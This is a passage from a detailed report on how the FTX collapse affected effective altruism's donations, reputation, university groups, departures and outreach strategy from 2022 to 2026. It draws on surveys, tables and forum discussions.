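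Freeman was more worried about existing supporters than about the public. Giving What We Can depends on its members to recommend it, and the most committed members, who were also the most likely to have followed the scandals, had become less willing to do so. A pledge is a big decision that people may consider for a long time, so the organisation also lost some who had been close to signing. Freeman blamed the scandals of early 2023 as well as FTX. By October he saw no strong sign of improvement.

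Other organisations had cut back their outreach too. In July 2023 CEA still believed that enough people were discovering EA and that it should focus on helping them learn more. With less promotion, sign-ups would have fallen even if EA's reputation had not changed. Bella added that CEA advertised the newsletter mainly on the introductory web page, so fewer visits to the page would lead to fewer newsletter sign-ups. The two declines are therefore not independent signs of lost interest.

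The loss of FTX grants had a similar effect. None of the counts distinguishes students who rejected EA from those nobody invited. AnonymousEAForumAccount suggested counting new sign-ups separately from cancellations, because a rise in cancellations would point to disillusionment, while a fall in sign-ups could just mean less outreach.

Some readers blamed high inflation and the fall in cryptocurrency prices, which had left donors with less to give. AnonymousEAForumAccount argued that neither explains a change in November 2022, because Bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its value in the year before the collapse and American inflation had been high since spring 2021. They added that a fall in asset prices might reduce donations but would not make people spend less time on a forum.

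The argument from timing works well for the number of donors, which grew until November, but much less well for the amount they gave. In the first nine months of 2023 donations to EA Funds were 23% lower than in the same months of 2022 and 57% lower than in 2021. These figures imply that donations had already fallen by 44% between 2021 and 2022, before the collapse:

(1 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.23) = 0.56

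2021 was an unusually good year, and a few large gifts can change the totals considerably. Freeman also saw large donations shrink from early 2022, as technology shares and cryptocurrencies lost value. The economy probably explains most of the fall in the amount given before November 2022, and FTX's collapse probably explains much of the fall in the number of donors afterwards.

The bad news, the loss of grants and the pause in campaigning all came within weeks of each other, so timing also cannot show how the collapse reduced participation. Freeman's account of reluctant supporters is the best evidence here that reputation mattered, though it rests on his impressions. The slump also lasted too long to be explained only by the end of the book's publicity, since the number of EA Funds donors was still falling in September 2023.

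### What the American public knew

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so FTX could not have turned them against it. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* describes a survey of 6,130 people in April 2022, before the book and the collapse. About 19% said they knew the term, but only 2.6% gave an explanation that made it very likely they did.

After the collapse, the polling company YouGov reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with EA. Rethink Priorities disputed this in *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), arguing that many people claim to know a term when they recognise only its parts. Over 12% of respondents claimed to have heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a phrase the researchers invented. In Rethink Priorities' own poll of October 2023, about 16% claimed to know of EA, but only about 3% appeared to know of it under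 a lenient check, and 1% under a stricter one.

The lower percentages make a large rise in awareness of EA after FTX unlikely. They do not show that EA had become less well known, because the researchers had added checks since 2022, for instance against people who looked up the answer. Rethink Priorities polled another 4,890 adults between July and September 2024 and about 5,600 more in early 2025, and awareness was still only 1% to 2%.

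Rethink Priorities also surveyed Americans' attitudes towards EA before and after the collapse. West reported that about 99% of those who knew of EA did not mention FTX, and that their attitudes were still positive and might have improved. People who also knew about FTX rated EA 1.5 standard deviations lower, but this estimate was very uncertain. So few people know of EA that even a large survey includes only a handful who connect it with FTX. If 2.6% of a sample of 6,130 know of EA, that is about 160 people, and 1% of those is one or two.

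A commenter objected to a similar survey of students, in which 13 of the 233 who had encountered EA brought up FTX. The students described what EA meant and where they first heard of it, and someone who learned of EA years earlier might answer both questions without mentioning a scandal that had since changed their opinion. Asking whether they had any concerns about EA would have been better. The same weakness may affect the 99% figure, though it matters less for the finding that few Americans knew of EA.

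Insiders reacted far more than the public, as predicted from the earlier scandals in charities and churches. The public's weaker reaction was only limited reassurance for people in AI safety, because the field depends on small groups who were more likely to know both names. West had heard that people working in policy were especially alarmed, but suspected that they overestimated how much others cared. A reader asked about machine-learning researchers and the technology industry around San Francisco, but West knew of no plans to survey them.

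### GiveWell and other effective-giving charities

Many people give to charities recommended by GiveWell, or through similar organisations, without taking any other part in EA. AnonymousEAForumAccount had no figures on whether donations through GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, had suffered. Li's data covered several comparable organisations, with estimates for 2023 made that August:

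| Organisation | Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving What We Can | People giving | 11,433 | 13,457 | 12,954 |
| Giving What We Can | Donations | $85.8 million | $44.9 million | $36.9 million |
| One for the World | People giving | 1,451 | 1,504 | 1,700 |
| One for the World | Donations | $1.8 million | $2.0 million | $2.3 million |
| Founders Pledge | Grants to charities | $61 million | $67 million | No estimate |
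| Animal Charity Evaluators | Gifts influenced, excluding the largest donors | $8.3 million | $8.4 million | No estimate |

Giving What We Can was likely to keep most of its donors even as new pledges dwindled. One for the World, whose members promise 1% of their income, expected to grow. Across all the effective-giving organisations Li studied, the number of donors was falling more slowly in 2023 (4%) than in 2022 (7%). Donations from people other than the largest funders were projected to rise by 24%, after falling 13% the year before. The projections are rough and count people who gave through two organisations twice, but they don't suggest that donors abandoned effective charities in general.

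West, relying mostly on anecdotes from organisations connected with Effective Ventures, guessed that FTX had hardly affected fundraising for particular causes but had mildly to moderately hurt fundraising for EA community building, on top of the loss of FTX's own money. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding movement building, while a few others gave more to fill the gap.

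Some donors who left EA Funds may have moved to GiveWell. In a discussion of *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, a commenter who appears to have worked at EA Funds guessed that its global health fund was receiving less because it now had good competitors. When the fund began, donors who wanted experts to choose global health projects for them had few alternatives, but GiveWell later offered similar funds. EA Funds also belonged to Effective Ventures, which had taken FTX money, so a careful donor in December 2022 could have preferred a charity without that problem and still agreed with EA. GiveWell could have gained from such donors, as Baptist churches gained from the Catholic scandal, though nobody counted them.

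### Participation in 2024

CEA later described moderate decreases in engagement with most of its programmes through 2023 and 2024, and wrote of "two years of continuous declines" on the Forum. The newsletter's subscriber count also fell gradually over the two years.

CEA wrote in its strategy for 2025 and 2026 that it had "explicitly deprioritized" growing the community during 2024 while it worked on its foundations. It called its new plan the first concerted effort to grow EA since FTX's collapse. The weak numbers of 2024 are poor evidence about EA's reputation, because CEA was the organisation best placed to recruit people.

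CEA later counted how many different people had used its programmes in 2024:

| Activity in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Read three or more pages of EffectiveAltruism.org | 31,000 |
| Clicked a link in the EA Newsletter | 12,354 |
| Logged in to the EA Forum | 11,318 |
| Attended an EAGx conference | 2,866 |
| Attended an EA Global conference | 2,294 |

Comparing these conference figures with those for 2022 overstates the decline in attendance. The 2022 totals, 4,102 for EA Global and 5,623 for EAGx, counted a person again for each conference they attended, while the 2024 totals count everyone once.

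By late 2024, members' satisfaction had largely recovered but participation was still below its peak, the same order of recovery as at Oxfam. In EA, however, the delay in participation was at least partly CEA's choice, since engagement with its programmes rose in 2025 once it made growth a goal again.

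## Student recruitment and university groups, 2022 to 2026

University groups had driven much of effective altruism's growth before the FTX collapse. They are a useful test of its reputation because each autumn brings new students with no loyalty to EA. In early 2023, few students connected EA with FTX. Even so, fewer students took EA courses that year in at least one country, while interest in AI safety courses was high.

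### From a discussion course to a career

A student typically starts with an introductory fellowship, a discussion course based on readings about EA that usually lasts eight weeks. Organisers then meet the most interested participants one to one and encourage them to attend conferences and apply for internships or jobs. CEA's Uni Groups Team reported that about 82% of undergraduates who applied to the regional EAGx conferences in 2024 and 2025 were accepted (*Uni Groups Team’s quick takes*).

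*Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (Joris, McCurdy and Dial, 2024) gives CEA's targets for student involvement at the ten universities it had chosen for extra support: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. By the academic year 2026–27, CEA wanted at least 50 students a year at each university to complete the fellowship, 15 to 20 to attend a conference, and at least eight to become highly engaged and take significant action because of EA principles. The last target is about one student for every six who complete the fellowship.

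Most groups in 2022 were well below that size. CEA's census that December covered 309 active groups, 150 of them at universities. Among groups of all kinds that ran a fellowship, the median had about 15 participants. CEA also found that the typical group drew no more people to its events than in 2020, but the median number of engaged members had risen from two to six. CEA counted members as engaged if they had spent 100 hours on EA material, had taken a step such as a pledge or a job application because of it, and had been in contact with the group at least twice in the past year. Before the collapse, EA was therefore reaching more students mainly by adding groups, while existing groups got more commitment from about the same number of people.

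AI safety gets many of its staff through student groups too. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which began in 2026 to help students found new groups, cites a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours points out that the AI industry is adding money and staff faster than the safety field, which makes new recruits more valuable.

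Kairos (2026), a non-profit that supports AI safety student groups and runs research training, identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs in the field after its programmes. It once expected its best participants to take one to three years to contribute much, but now estimates five to nine months, partly because more people are making risky moves such as leaving university early. If that is right, a change in student interest can affect the supply of AI safety staff within a year.

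### Students and organisers in early 2023

In May 2023 CEA asked some university organisers how worried they were about the way other students saw their group. The average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn.

Rethink Priorities surveyed students from November 2022 to February 2023. Of the 233 who had come across EA, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Most students had no opinion of EA that a scandal could damage. In a survey at New York University, only 7.4% knew what EA was, and the researchers estimated that a similar share had never heard of it but would be very sympathetic to it.

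A rate of 5.6% is low, but it is high enough for most organisers to have a story about FTX. If an organiser talks to 50 students who know of EA, the chance that at least one brings up the scandal is:

1 − 0.944^50 ≈ 94%

One first-year organiser described two unpleasant incidents in a reply to *How are university groups going post FTX*. About 200 people visited the group's stall at a clubs fair, and one came only to tell the organisers that EA let rich people feel good while they did harm elsewhere. Another club later withdrew from a joint event after its members raised concerns about EA, but it did not say what the concerns were. The organiser suspected that FTX had played a part both times but could not confirm it. The second incident, which a survey of individual students would not have picked up, probably mattered more because the group lost access to another club's members.

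CEA had no earlier answers to compare with the 3.8, so the figure cannot show whether organisers had become more worried. The survey also left out anyone who had already given up organising. The president of Columbia's EA group, for example, resigned and left the movement. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, the former president criticised poor reasoning in student groups, manipulative retreats and the payment of organisers. A group run by one or two students may not survive losing an organiser. CEA (2024) identified incomplete handovers between organisers as a common reason groups fail to last.

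Organisers would have no record of students who read about FTX and then ignored an EA poster, and Rethink Priorities had not asked students about their concerns. Both surveys also took place before Bankman-Fried's trial put the fraud back in the news. They are good evidence that FTX did not dominate campus conversations in early 2023, but weak evidence that EA lost no recruits because of it.

### Courses on EA and courses on AI

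Attendance is a better guide, though few groups published it. A Dutch contributor to the same discussion counted about 291 students who completed an introductory EA fellowship at universities in the Netherlands in 2022, and about 212 in 2023. This 27% fall was somewhat larger than the 18% fall CEA projected for its online course. The count excluded AI safety courses. Organisers had told the contributor that students showed far less interest in EA programmes but a lot of interest in AI safety.

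Kuhan Jeyapragasam, who had run Stanford's EA group before helping to set up MIT AI Alignment, saw the same preference in the United States. In *AI safety field building vs EA CB* (2023), he wrote that AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as EA programmes, with similar publicity. The ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant experience. He believed the ratios at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge were similar but slightly smaller.

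He gave several reasons for building AI safety groups separately:

- A course on a specific technical subject attracts students who already have skills in it, and gives them knowledge they can use in a job.
- Graduate students and professors are more willing to join a group that works on their subject.
- Many people who work full-time on AI risk are not mainly motivated by altruism towards strangers or future generations.
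- Student groups that pay organisers or rent offices look odd if they present themselves as charitable.
- The scandals had damaged EA's name, while public concern about AI was rising.

Jeyapragasam thought the damage to EA's reputation was justified, but it had affected students at top universities much less than he expected. Most of them took FTX as proof that cryptocurrency was absurd. He emphasised the appeal of AI as a subject more than dislike of EA. This is one organiser's view after about a year. He also warned that a large number of applications might not lead to many careers.

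The MIT ratio also has no equivalent from before November 2022, so it cannot show how much the collapse changed students' preferences. AI safety groups were not a response to the collapse. *AI safety university groups*, an early argument for founding them, reported that nine university groups had already run a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. By then, about 50 EA groups had started with the introductory EA programme. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would have drawn students to AI courses in any case.

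### Separate groups with members in common

Organisers who cared most about AI had to decide how far their EA group should focus on AI safety. Jessica McCurdy, who worked on groups at CEA, wrote in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be* (2023) that she would be confused about this in their place. She advised them to consider which kind of group they would run well, since a good EA group might produce more AI safety researchers than a mediocre AI safety group.

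McCurdy also worried that one kind of group, AI safety or EA, might displace the other, as EA groups had earlier replaced nearly all the separate student groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. She hoped that within a year or two the 5 to 15 best universities for AI would have both a strong AI safety group and an EA group. By October 2024, according to Joris and colleagues, groups devoted to a single cause were flourishing at many universities, and all ten of the universities they had chosen still had an EA group.

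EA and AI safety groups often shared people and money. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that the founders of the AI safety group at the University of British Columbia found some of their first colleagues through the university's EA club. They had hoped to interest one to three students, but their events drew more than 30 people on average in the first academic year, and over 50 took part in their programmes. They were unsure how much this had changed anyone's career. Open Philanthropy's *Arcadia Impact — University Group Support* records a single grant of $405,254 in November 2023 for EA and AI safety groups at four universities in London, along with a shared workspace.

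These examples suggest that EA groups more often continued alongside AI safety groups than turned into them. Some organisers moved from EA to AI safety, as Jeyapragasam did, but they usually founded a new group and left others to run the EA one. An EA group could still suffer if its best organiser left.

The organisations that supported the groups separated more completely. CEA began mentoring AI safety organisers because they asked for help, and in February 2024 it hired Agustín Covarrubias to run this work. That August, he and Neav Topaz moved the work out of CEA and founded Kairos. CEA explained the move as part of its focus on principles-first community building, which means recruiting people to EA's general way of reasoning and letting them choose among causes. The split reflected CEA's own strategy as much as the preferences of AI safety students.

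Kairos accepted 35 organisers from 31 AI safety groups in its first independent round, in autumn 2024. CEA's equivalent programme accepted 97 organisers from 66 EA groups that autumn. By 2026 Kairos was supporting over 100 organisers a semester, about as many as CEA had in 2024. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative.

Demand for research training has risen even faster. SPAR, a programme run by Kairos that pairs beginners with research mentors, received 6,000 applications for its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier. More of the applications were weak, but the number of strong ones also rose. Many applicants told Kairos that they had applied because of recent events in AI, including Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. These applicants may have come to AI safety without any contact with EA.

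### Pay for student organisers

EA donors paid some student group organisers for their time, although most student clubs rely on volunteers. In 2022 CEA ended its own scheme for a few leading universities. *CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* directed organisers to new fellowships at Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, which thus took over this spending in the months before FTX collapsed. CEA still guaranteed stipends to organisers of new groups, but stopped in late 2023 because it thought the money could do more good elsewhere.

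Open Philanthropy made a larger change at the end of 2024. It stopped accepting applications from EA groups, referring them back to CEA, and stopped offering new stipends to undergraduate organisers at groups of every kind. Those stipends had typically been $21 to $27 an hour in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain.

Open Philanthropy had found in surveys that pay made organisers more motivated and led them to work longer hours, and that some could not have organised without it. But organisers also reported that other students took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the stipends. Open Philanthropy decided that organisers already had enough unusual ideas to explain and should not have to defend their pay as well. It applied the same reasoning to AI safety groups, so this reputational problem did not depend on the EA name.

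Oliver Habryka objected that if paying organisers is cost-effective, stopping it to look frugal wastes money. It would also be awkward to explain for a group that teaches cost-effectiveness. Another commenter replied that a group's main job is to attract people to altruism, and that pay makes this harder. The reply has some merit, but Open Philanthropy's evidence came from organisers, not from the students who might have stayed away, so nobody knows how many potential recruits the stipends put off.

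Some organisers were more worried about who could afford to do the work. One who ran a group alone told CEA that a grant had been the most important thing in getting it started, and feared that only well-off students would now be able to lead groups. An organiser working ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have earned $6,300 to $8,100 at the American rates, a large sum for a student. By comparison, CEA's grants for expenses such as food and books between August 2023 and June 2024 totalled $122,077 for 52 groups, or about $2,350 each.

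The new rules were harder on EA groups than on AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy kept paying graduate students who organised AI safety groups. CEA had no system for paying part-time organisers of EA groups when it took over, and was still considering one. It continued to fund full-time organisers, but there were only two.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed the AI safety funding to Kairos as well, because it prefers to leave small grants to organisations that know the recipients. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, promised to fund groups at about the same level as before, starting with $500 each, and told EA groups to apply to CEA instead. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, still funded Kairos, and in 2026 gave it $50 million for two years.

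### Campus figures for 2024 and 2025

CEA's engagement figures grew by 20% to 25% overall in 2025, and some of the fastest growth was on campus. CEA reports separately on the pilot programme for leading universities and on a broader programme that offers mentoring and materials to many more groups. The figures for the broader programme are rounded.

| Programme | Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
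| Pilot universities | Attended an introductory event | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| Pilot universities | Completed the fellowship | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Pilot universities | Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | +133% |
| Broader support | Attended an introductory event | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Broader support | Completed the fellowship | 650 | 700 | +8% |
| Broader support | Highly engaged members | 200 | 275 | +38% |

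The changes in the table are calculated from the counts. CEA's percentages are too high for three of the measures, apparently because it gave the 2025 number as a percentage of the 2024 number. For example, it reported 209% growth in fellowship graduates at the pilot universities, but the 2025 total is about 208% of the 2024 total, an increase of about 108%.

The totals could have risen because each group grew or because CEA supported more groups. The pilot had ten groups in October 2024, so it averaged about 11 fellowship graduates per group that year. If it still had ten in 2025, the average rose to between 23 and 24. The pilot would have needed about 21 groups in 2025 to keep the average at its 2024 level, and 31 to do the same for average attendance at introductory events. CEA planned to strengthen the original ten before deciding whether to expand, so most of the increase probably came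 from growth within groups.

Timing could explain more of the increase. The pilot began in July 2024, and if CEA counted only autumn activities that year, the 2025 figures cover roughly twice as much teaching time. The number of graduates could then double without any growth per term. Attendance at introductory events more than tripled, so it would still have risen per term.

The pilot's totals could also have risen because CEA moved groups into it from the broader programme. Combining the two programmes removes that effect, and the combined figures show fellowship graduates rising from about 763 to 935 (23%) and highly engaged members from about 236 to 359 (52%). The 23% is a more cautious estimate of how much campus recruitment grew, though it still depends on how many groups CEA supported in each year.

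At the pilot universities, the ratio of fellowship graduates to people at introductory events fell from 55% to 37%. The additional visitors were probably more casual, which is normal when a group advertises more widely. There was about one highly engaged member for every three fellowship graduates in both years, so the groups do not seem to have grown by accepting less committed people.

A bad reputation among students can fade as they graduate, without anyone changing their mind, so this growth does not show that the students of 2022 had forgiven EA. Most undergraduates who arrived in autumn 2025 were still at school when FTX went bankrupt, and nearly everyone who was on a four-year degree at the time of the bankruptcy had left by the end of 2026. The organisers lost in 2023 are harder to replace, since a group that closed that year could not recruit any of the students who came later.

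## People who left and the reasons they gave

Surveys of members miss most people who have left, but some leavers have publicly explained why they left. Of eight who did so in detail, only one gave the scandals of 2022 and 2023 as a main cause. The others wrote about poor reasoning, the turn towards AI, how people had treated them, or moral disagreement with the movement. Two of the eight now work on AI risk outside EA.

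### Drop-out before the collapse

People had always left EA, so a departure in 2023 does not need a scandal to explain it. The fullest estimate of the normal rate comes from Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on 'value drift'*. "Value drift" is the movement's term for a change in what a person cares about. Todd counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped engaging with the community and had also stopped doing the kinds of work it considers high-impact. He gathered six sets of figures:

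| Group | Period | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| People giving about half their income, or the equivalent (16) | 5 years | 44% |
| People giving about 10% (22) | 5 years | 64% |
| CEA's team in 2011 (17) | 9 years | 18% |
| Everyone at a CEA weekend retreat in 2014 (69) | 6 years | 14% |
| Speakers at that retreat (24) | 6 years | 4% |
| People who took the 2014 EA Survey (about 1,500) | 4 years | 40% |
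| People who had made the career changes 80,000 Hours valued most (about 27) | About 2 years | 0% |
| Giving What We Can members | 5 years | 23% |

The figures on donors come from Joey Savoie's informal count of people he knew. They overstate how many people left completely, because about five of the seven who stopped giving half their income still gave around 10%. Savoie reported in *Empirical data on value drift* that most of those who drifted had been very confident they would stay altruistic, which is another reason not to rely on members' stated intentions to stay.

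Todd estimated that about 10% of the most engaged and socially connected members would become less involved over five years, compared with 20% of the 2,000 or so most engaged people and 40% of Giving What We Can members with few other ties to EA. He warned that EA had not yet been through a major public scandal. If people tend to leave during scandals, the past rate would underestimate the future one.

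West (2021), in *Retention in EA*, asked about 20 people, mostly organisers of groups outside universities, why members leave. Eleven said that people could not find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned cultural fit, personal conflict or disagreement about causes, though only one brought up causes specifically. Seven mentioned a big life event such as moving or having a child, and five mentioned burnout or poor mental health. These were impressions of other people's motives, and a reader suggested that some people thought to have left had taken useful jobs outside EA organisations.

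### The fraud and the other scandals

The clearest case of a scandal driving someone away is a student group leader who posted *I No Longer Feel Comfortable in EA* under a pseudonym in February 2023. The writer complained of being "asked to answer for the actions of a man who defrauded millions". They also objected to the purchase of "castles", to being associated with sexual predators, and to money going to AI researchers instead of poor countries. They had once been proud to call themselves an EA and now felt shame as well.

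Kagan had resigned from a board over what leaders did. The student mainly resented having to answer for those leaders, which is an example of stigma by association as Goffman described it. The student did not announce a resignation from the group and still intended to take the Giving What We Can pledge.

Few of the replies were about FTX. Some readers objected to the wording about the misconduct reports, and the writer changed it. Others disputed the complaint about AI money, arguing that no cause has a prior claim to a donor's funds. One added that global health was still EA's largest cause and would probably gain ground now that FTX's money had gone. The writer answered that funders such as Open Philanthropy have limited budgets, so more for AI means less for the poor. AI funding would have given the writer a reason to be unhappy even without the scandals, though perhaps not a reason to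 be ashamed.

### Mistreatment and burnout

*My lament to EA* describes more personal harm. The writer, a woman who had joined EA at university five years earlier, had burned out and been hurt by people she kept meeting at work and at events. In EA, the same person could be a friend, a colleague and a boss. She also felt pressure to accept relationship customs that did not suit her. She mentions FTX mostly as an illustration, describing how she had watched some organisers chase grants during the boom and turn bitter when the money ran out.

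She was also hurt by CEA's decision to prioritise leading universities, and most of the discussion was about that. A member of CEA's groups team replied that a small team has to choose, and that these universities have the highest concentration of future influential people. Another described starting a group in Chile with CEA's support and later being hired by CEA. The writer said she had always understood the reasoning, but it had felt as if CEA had favourites. She was sad that so many readers had missed the point.

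Some people feel that the community left them. *From passion to depression and pessimism* describes a case that involved no scandal. Former colleagues and conference contacts stopped getting in touch with the writer, who suspected that they had only been interested in the writer's prestigious employer.

### Poor reasoning

*EA renaissance or diaspora* identifies Dave Banerjee as the former president of Columbia's EA group. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he recalled attending a San Francisco conference and a retreat within three months of getting involved. Nearly everyone at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it. Other members approved, and nobody asked him why he had changed his mind.

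He later did the same to others. He asked five students on his introductory course to name the most pressing problem, and two chose AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences and advanced courses, but did not follow up with the three who had chosen climate change or global health. He did not mention FTX as a reason for leaving.

In a long reply, one commenter agreed that the movement puts social pressure on people's beliefs, and pointed out that a local group can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought carefully. Banerjee suspected that he was overestimating course leaders' influence on students, since those who stay may already have held similar views.

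The former EA student leader objected to how students reached their conclusions, but did not claim that the conclusions were wrong. He now researches AI policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where he works on preventing extreme concentrations of power, according to MATS's profile of him, *Dave Banerjee*. IAPS's own profile lists a fellowship in AI governance and two AI safety training programmes in between.

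Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a writer with long ties to EA and the rationalists, announced on Facebook in about May 2024 that she had quit. She and her friend Timothy Telleen-Lawton then recorded a debate, which she introduced in *Why I quit effective altruism and why Timothy Telleen-Lawton is staying* (2024). Before leaving, she had tried to change EA, including by criticising what she saw as dishonest arguments for veganism. She also disliked how heavily EA recruited students, and did not respect its leaders. Telleen-Lawton agreed that leaving was right for her but wanted to put more effort into fixing the movement.

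Readers of *Why I quit effective altruism* disagreed about whether bad systems or bad values caused the recruiting problem. A commenter from the funding platform Manifund blamed systems, saying that the people who set recruitment strategy rarely see what becomes of the recruits. Another blamed a culture too willing to sacrifice candour for publicity or impact. The answer affects whether it makes sense to stay, because collecting better feedback is much easier than changing members' values.

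A reader who gave mostly to GiveWell's charities said on Van Nostrand's site that leaders hardly mattered to someone on the edge of the movement. That fits the surveys, in which highly engaged members worried most about leaders.

### The turn towards AI

Some people left EA because they thought it focused too much on AI, while Holly Elmore left because she thought it was too friendly with the companies building AI.

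*Why I'm leaving* describes joining EA for concrete projects and watching attention move to existential risks, then to the possible effects of future technologies on hypothetical beings. The writer thought the movement kept accepting smaller probabilities in exchange for larger imagined benefits, and believed that questionable people were using EA's openness to promote their views. They planned to keep donating, but not under the EA name.

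An Open Philanthropy employee suggested following concrete charities on Twitter and filtering AI out of the Forum. A community builder replied that this would not change which projects received funding, or the impression newcomers got from 80,000 Hours that they had to work on AI. The community builder often heard the same thing from several people. Another reader downvoted the post because it repeated familiar complaints without evidence. That criticism is fair if the post was meant to persuade, but less so if it was meant to explain a decision.

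Elmore, a former researcher at Rethink Priorities, left to work on PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. FTX was not her reason for leaving, and she thought EA had been "too eager to accept fault" for crimes that a few people committed without its knowledge. She thought ordinary members were more to blame for making OpenAI and Anthropic look safe than for those crimes. In June 2025, she complained in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* of a "courage problem", meaning that people were afraid to oppose AI companies or to lose standing with them.

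In her farewell, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, Elmore told members to be ashamed of their complicity. One reader replied that they had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, and that dismissing people like them was a mistake. Another cited a survey of Forum users in which 60% wanted AI companies to pause now, pause later or never build human-level AI, and 5% wanted them to speed up. A third answered that Elmore was criticizing people who believe the companies may kill everyone but still befriend their staff or work for them. The survey does not show how many members fit that description.

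### Moral disagreement

Lila posted *Why I left EA* years before FTX went bankrupt. She had stopped believing in utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall, and much of EA then made less sense to her. She no longer accepted calculations that multiply a tiny chance of success by an enormous benefit, and she thought EA undervalued the special harm of violence. The principles she still held, such as giving generously to charities that work, seemed to her too ordinary to justify belonging to a movement.

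Defenders replied that EA does not require utilitarianism. One pointed out that 44% of respondents to the 2015 EA Survey were not utilitarians, and another said that someone who thinks violence is worse than disease can give violence more weight in the calculation. Both are reasonable defences of the ideas, but Lila had said she was describing a change in herself and did not want a debate.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and now one of EA's harshest critics, changed sides in about 2019 or 2020. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) opens its case against EA with Bankman-Fried and goes on to Wytham Abbey. Torres had changed sides at least two years before either scandal, so neither can have been the cause. Torres also helped create the Wytham Abbey scandal, and claims that most effective altruists learned of the purchase from a Torres tweet.

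### What people gave up and what they kept

People can give up EA's ideas, leave its community, quit its organisations or stop using its name, and few did all four. The table lists a scandal as the "occasion" for leaving if it strengthened a complaint that had other causes.

| Account | Role of the scandals | Gave up | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why I left EA* | Absent | Ideas and community | Veganism |
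| Torres | Absent at the time, cited later | Ideas and community | Interest in EA as a critic |
| *I No Longer Feel Comfortable in EA* | Cause, along with AI funding | Sense of belonging | Friends and plan to pledge |
| *University EA Groups Need Fixing* | Absent | Community and post as president | Friends; later worked on AI risk |
| *Why I quit effective altruism* | Not a main stated reason | Membership and name | Ties to the rationalists |
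| *Why I'm leaving* | Absent | Name and Forum | Donations to concrete projects |
| *My lament to EA* | Occasion | Community life | Research field, friends and some use of the Forum |
| Elmore | Absent | Name and community | Work on AI risk |

Only Lila and Torres clearly rejected central ideas of EA. Like the American Catholics, the people who left mostly kept their beliefs. Under Todd's definition, Banerjee and Elmore would not count as dropouts, because they still do work that effective altruists consider valuable.

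In *You can just leave EA*, Elmore argued that people can keep their EA friends and conversations without the label. She considered funding a harder case, because accepting a grant creates a bond with the funder and some responsibility for its conduct. A reader working in global health replied that they called themselves an effective altruist because they wanted to find the best ways to help others, and did not accept that the name committed them to anything more.

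Working in AI safety could also be a reason to stay. One person who answered the student group leader in 2023 had never felt comfortable in EA, but thought being connected to it was probably more useful in AI safety than in global health. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (2025) that he still identified as an effective altruist. He condemned the fraud at FTX but did not think it counted against trying to do good effectively.

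Some departures are temporary. LotteG (2024), in *There and back again*, described leaving and returning after first discovering EA as a student in 2016.

### The accounts as evidence

These eight people are a tiny and unusual sample. If Todd's 20% estimate for the 2,000 most engaged members still held, and they cut back at a steady rate, the share doing so in the four years after the collapse would have been:

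1 − 0.8^(4/5) ≈ 16%

That is about 330 people leaving, even without a scandal. Hardly any of them would have explained their reasons publicly, and those who did probably had stronger opinions than the rest. The most common reason in West's interviews was that people could not find a way to contribute, but none of the eight gave this as their main reason. People who stop attending after a failed job search have little to write about publicly.

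People who left may also misremember how their views changed. Banerjee and Van Nostrand both describe falling in love with EA and then out of it. *Leaning into EA disillusionment* describes a similar infatuation, in which newcomers trust the community's conclusions without checking them all and may devote years to EA. A disappointed person can easily exaggerate how trusting they once were, or how clearly they saw the problems later.

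The scandals may have influenced the writers more than they realised. Banerjee changed his mind after rereading well-known criticisms of EA, and FTX could have made them more persuasive even if he didn't think of FTX as a reason. Elmore's account is better evidence that FTX was irrelevant to her decision, because she considered the fraud and said EA had taken too much blame for it.

Todd suggested choosing a sample of members in advance, recording what might predict their departure, and tracing all of them five years later. CEA could still do something similar with its attendee lists from conferences in early 2022. Comparing those attendees with the ones from 2014 would show whether more people left after the collapse, including people who never gave a reason.

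## General principles or AI, 2023 to 2026

The organisations that run EA outreach faced the same choice as student organisers. They could teach EA's general way of reasoning, or recruit people directly to work on AI risk, with or without EA ideas (AI-focused community building). CEA chose general principles in 2024, and 80,000 Hours chose AI in 2025. The FTX collapse helped start the argument, but most of the reasons each side has given since concern AI itself.

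### The working group of 2023

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited several colleagues, staff from CEA and 80,000 Hours, and MacAskill to discuss whether outreach should concentrate more on individual causes. Besides FTX, they were responding to rapid progress in AI and the growing acceptance of AI risk as a mainstream concern. They met only twice, partly because they struggled to find disagreements that would change what anyone did. Eight people then rated a list of proposals anonymously:

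| Proposal or question | Answers on a scale from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Move outreach from EA towards individual causes (5 means no change) | 6 to 8, and one 3 |
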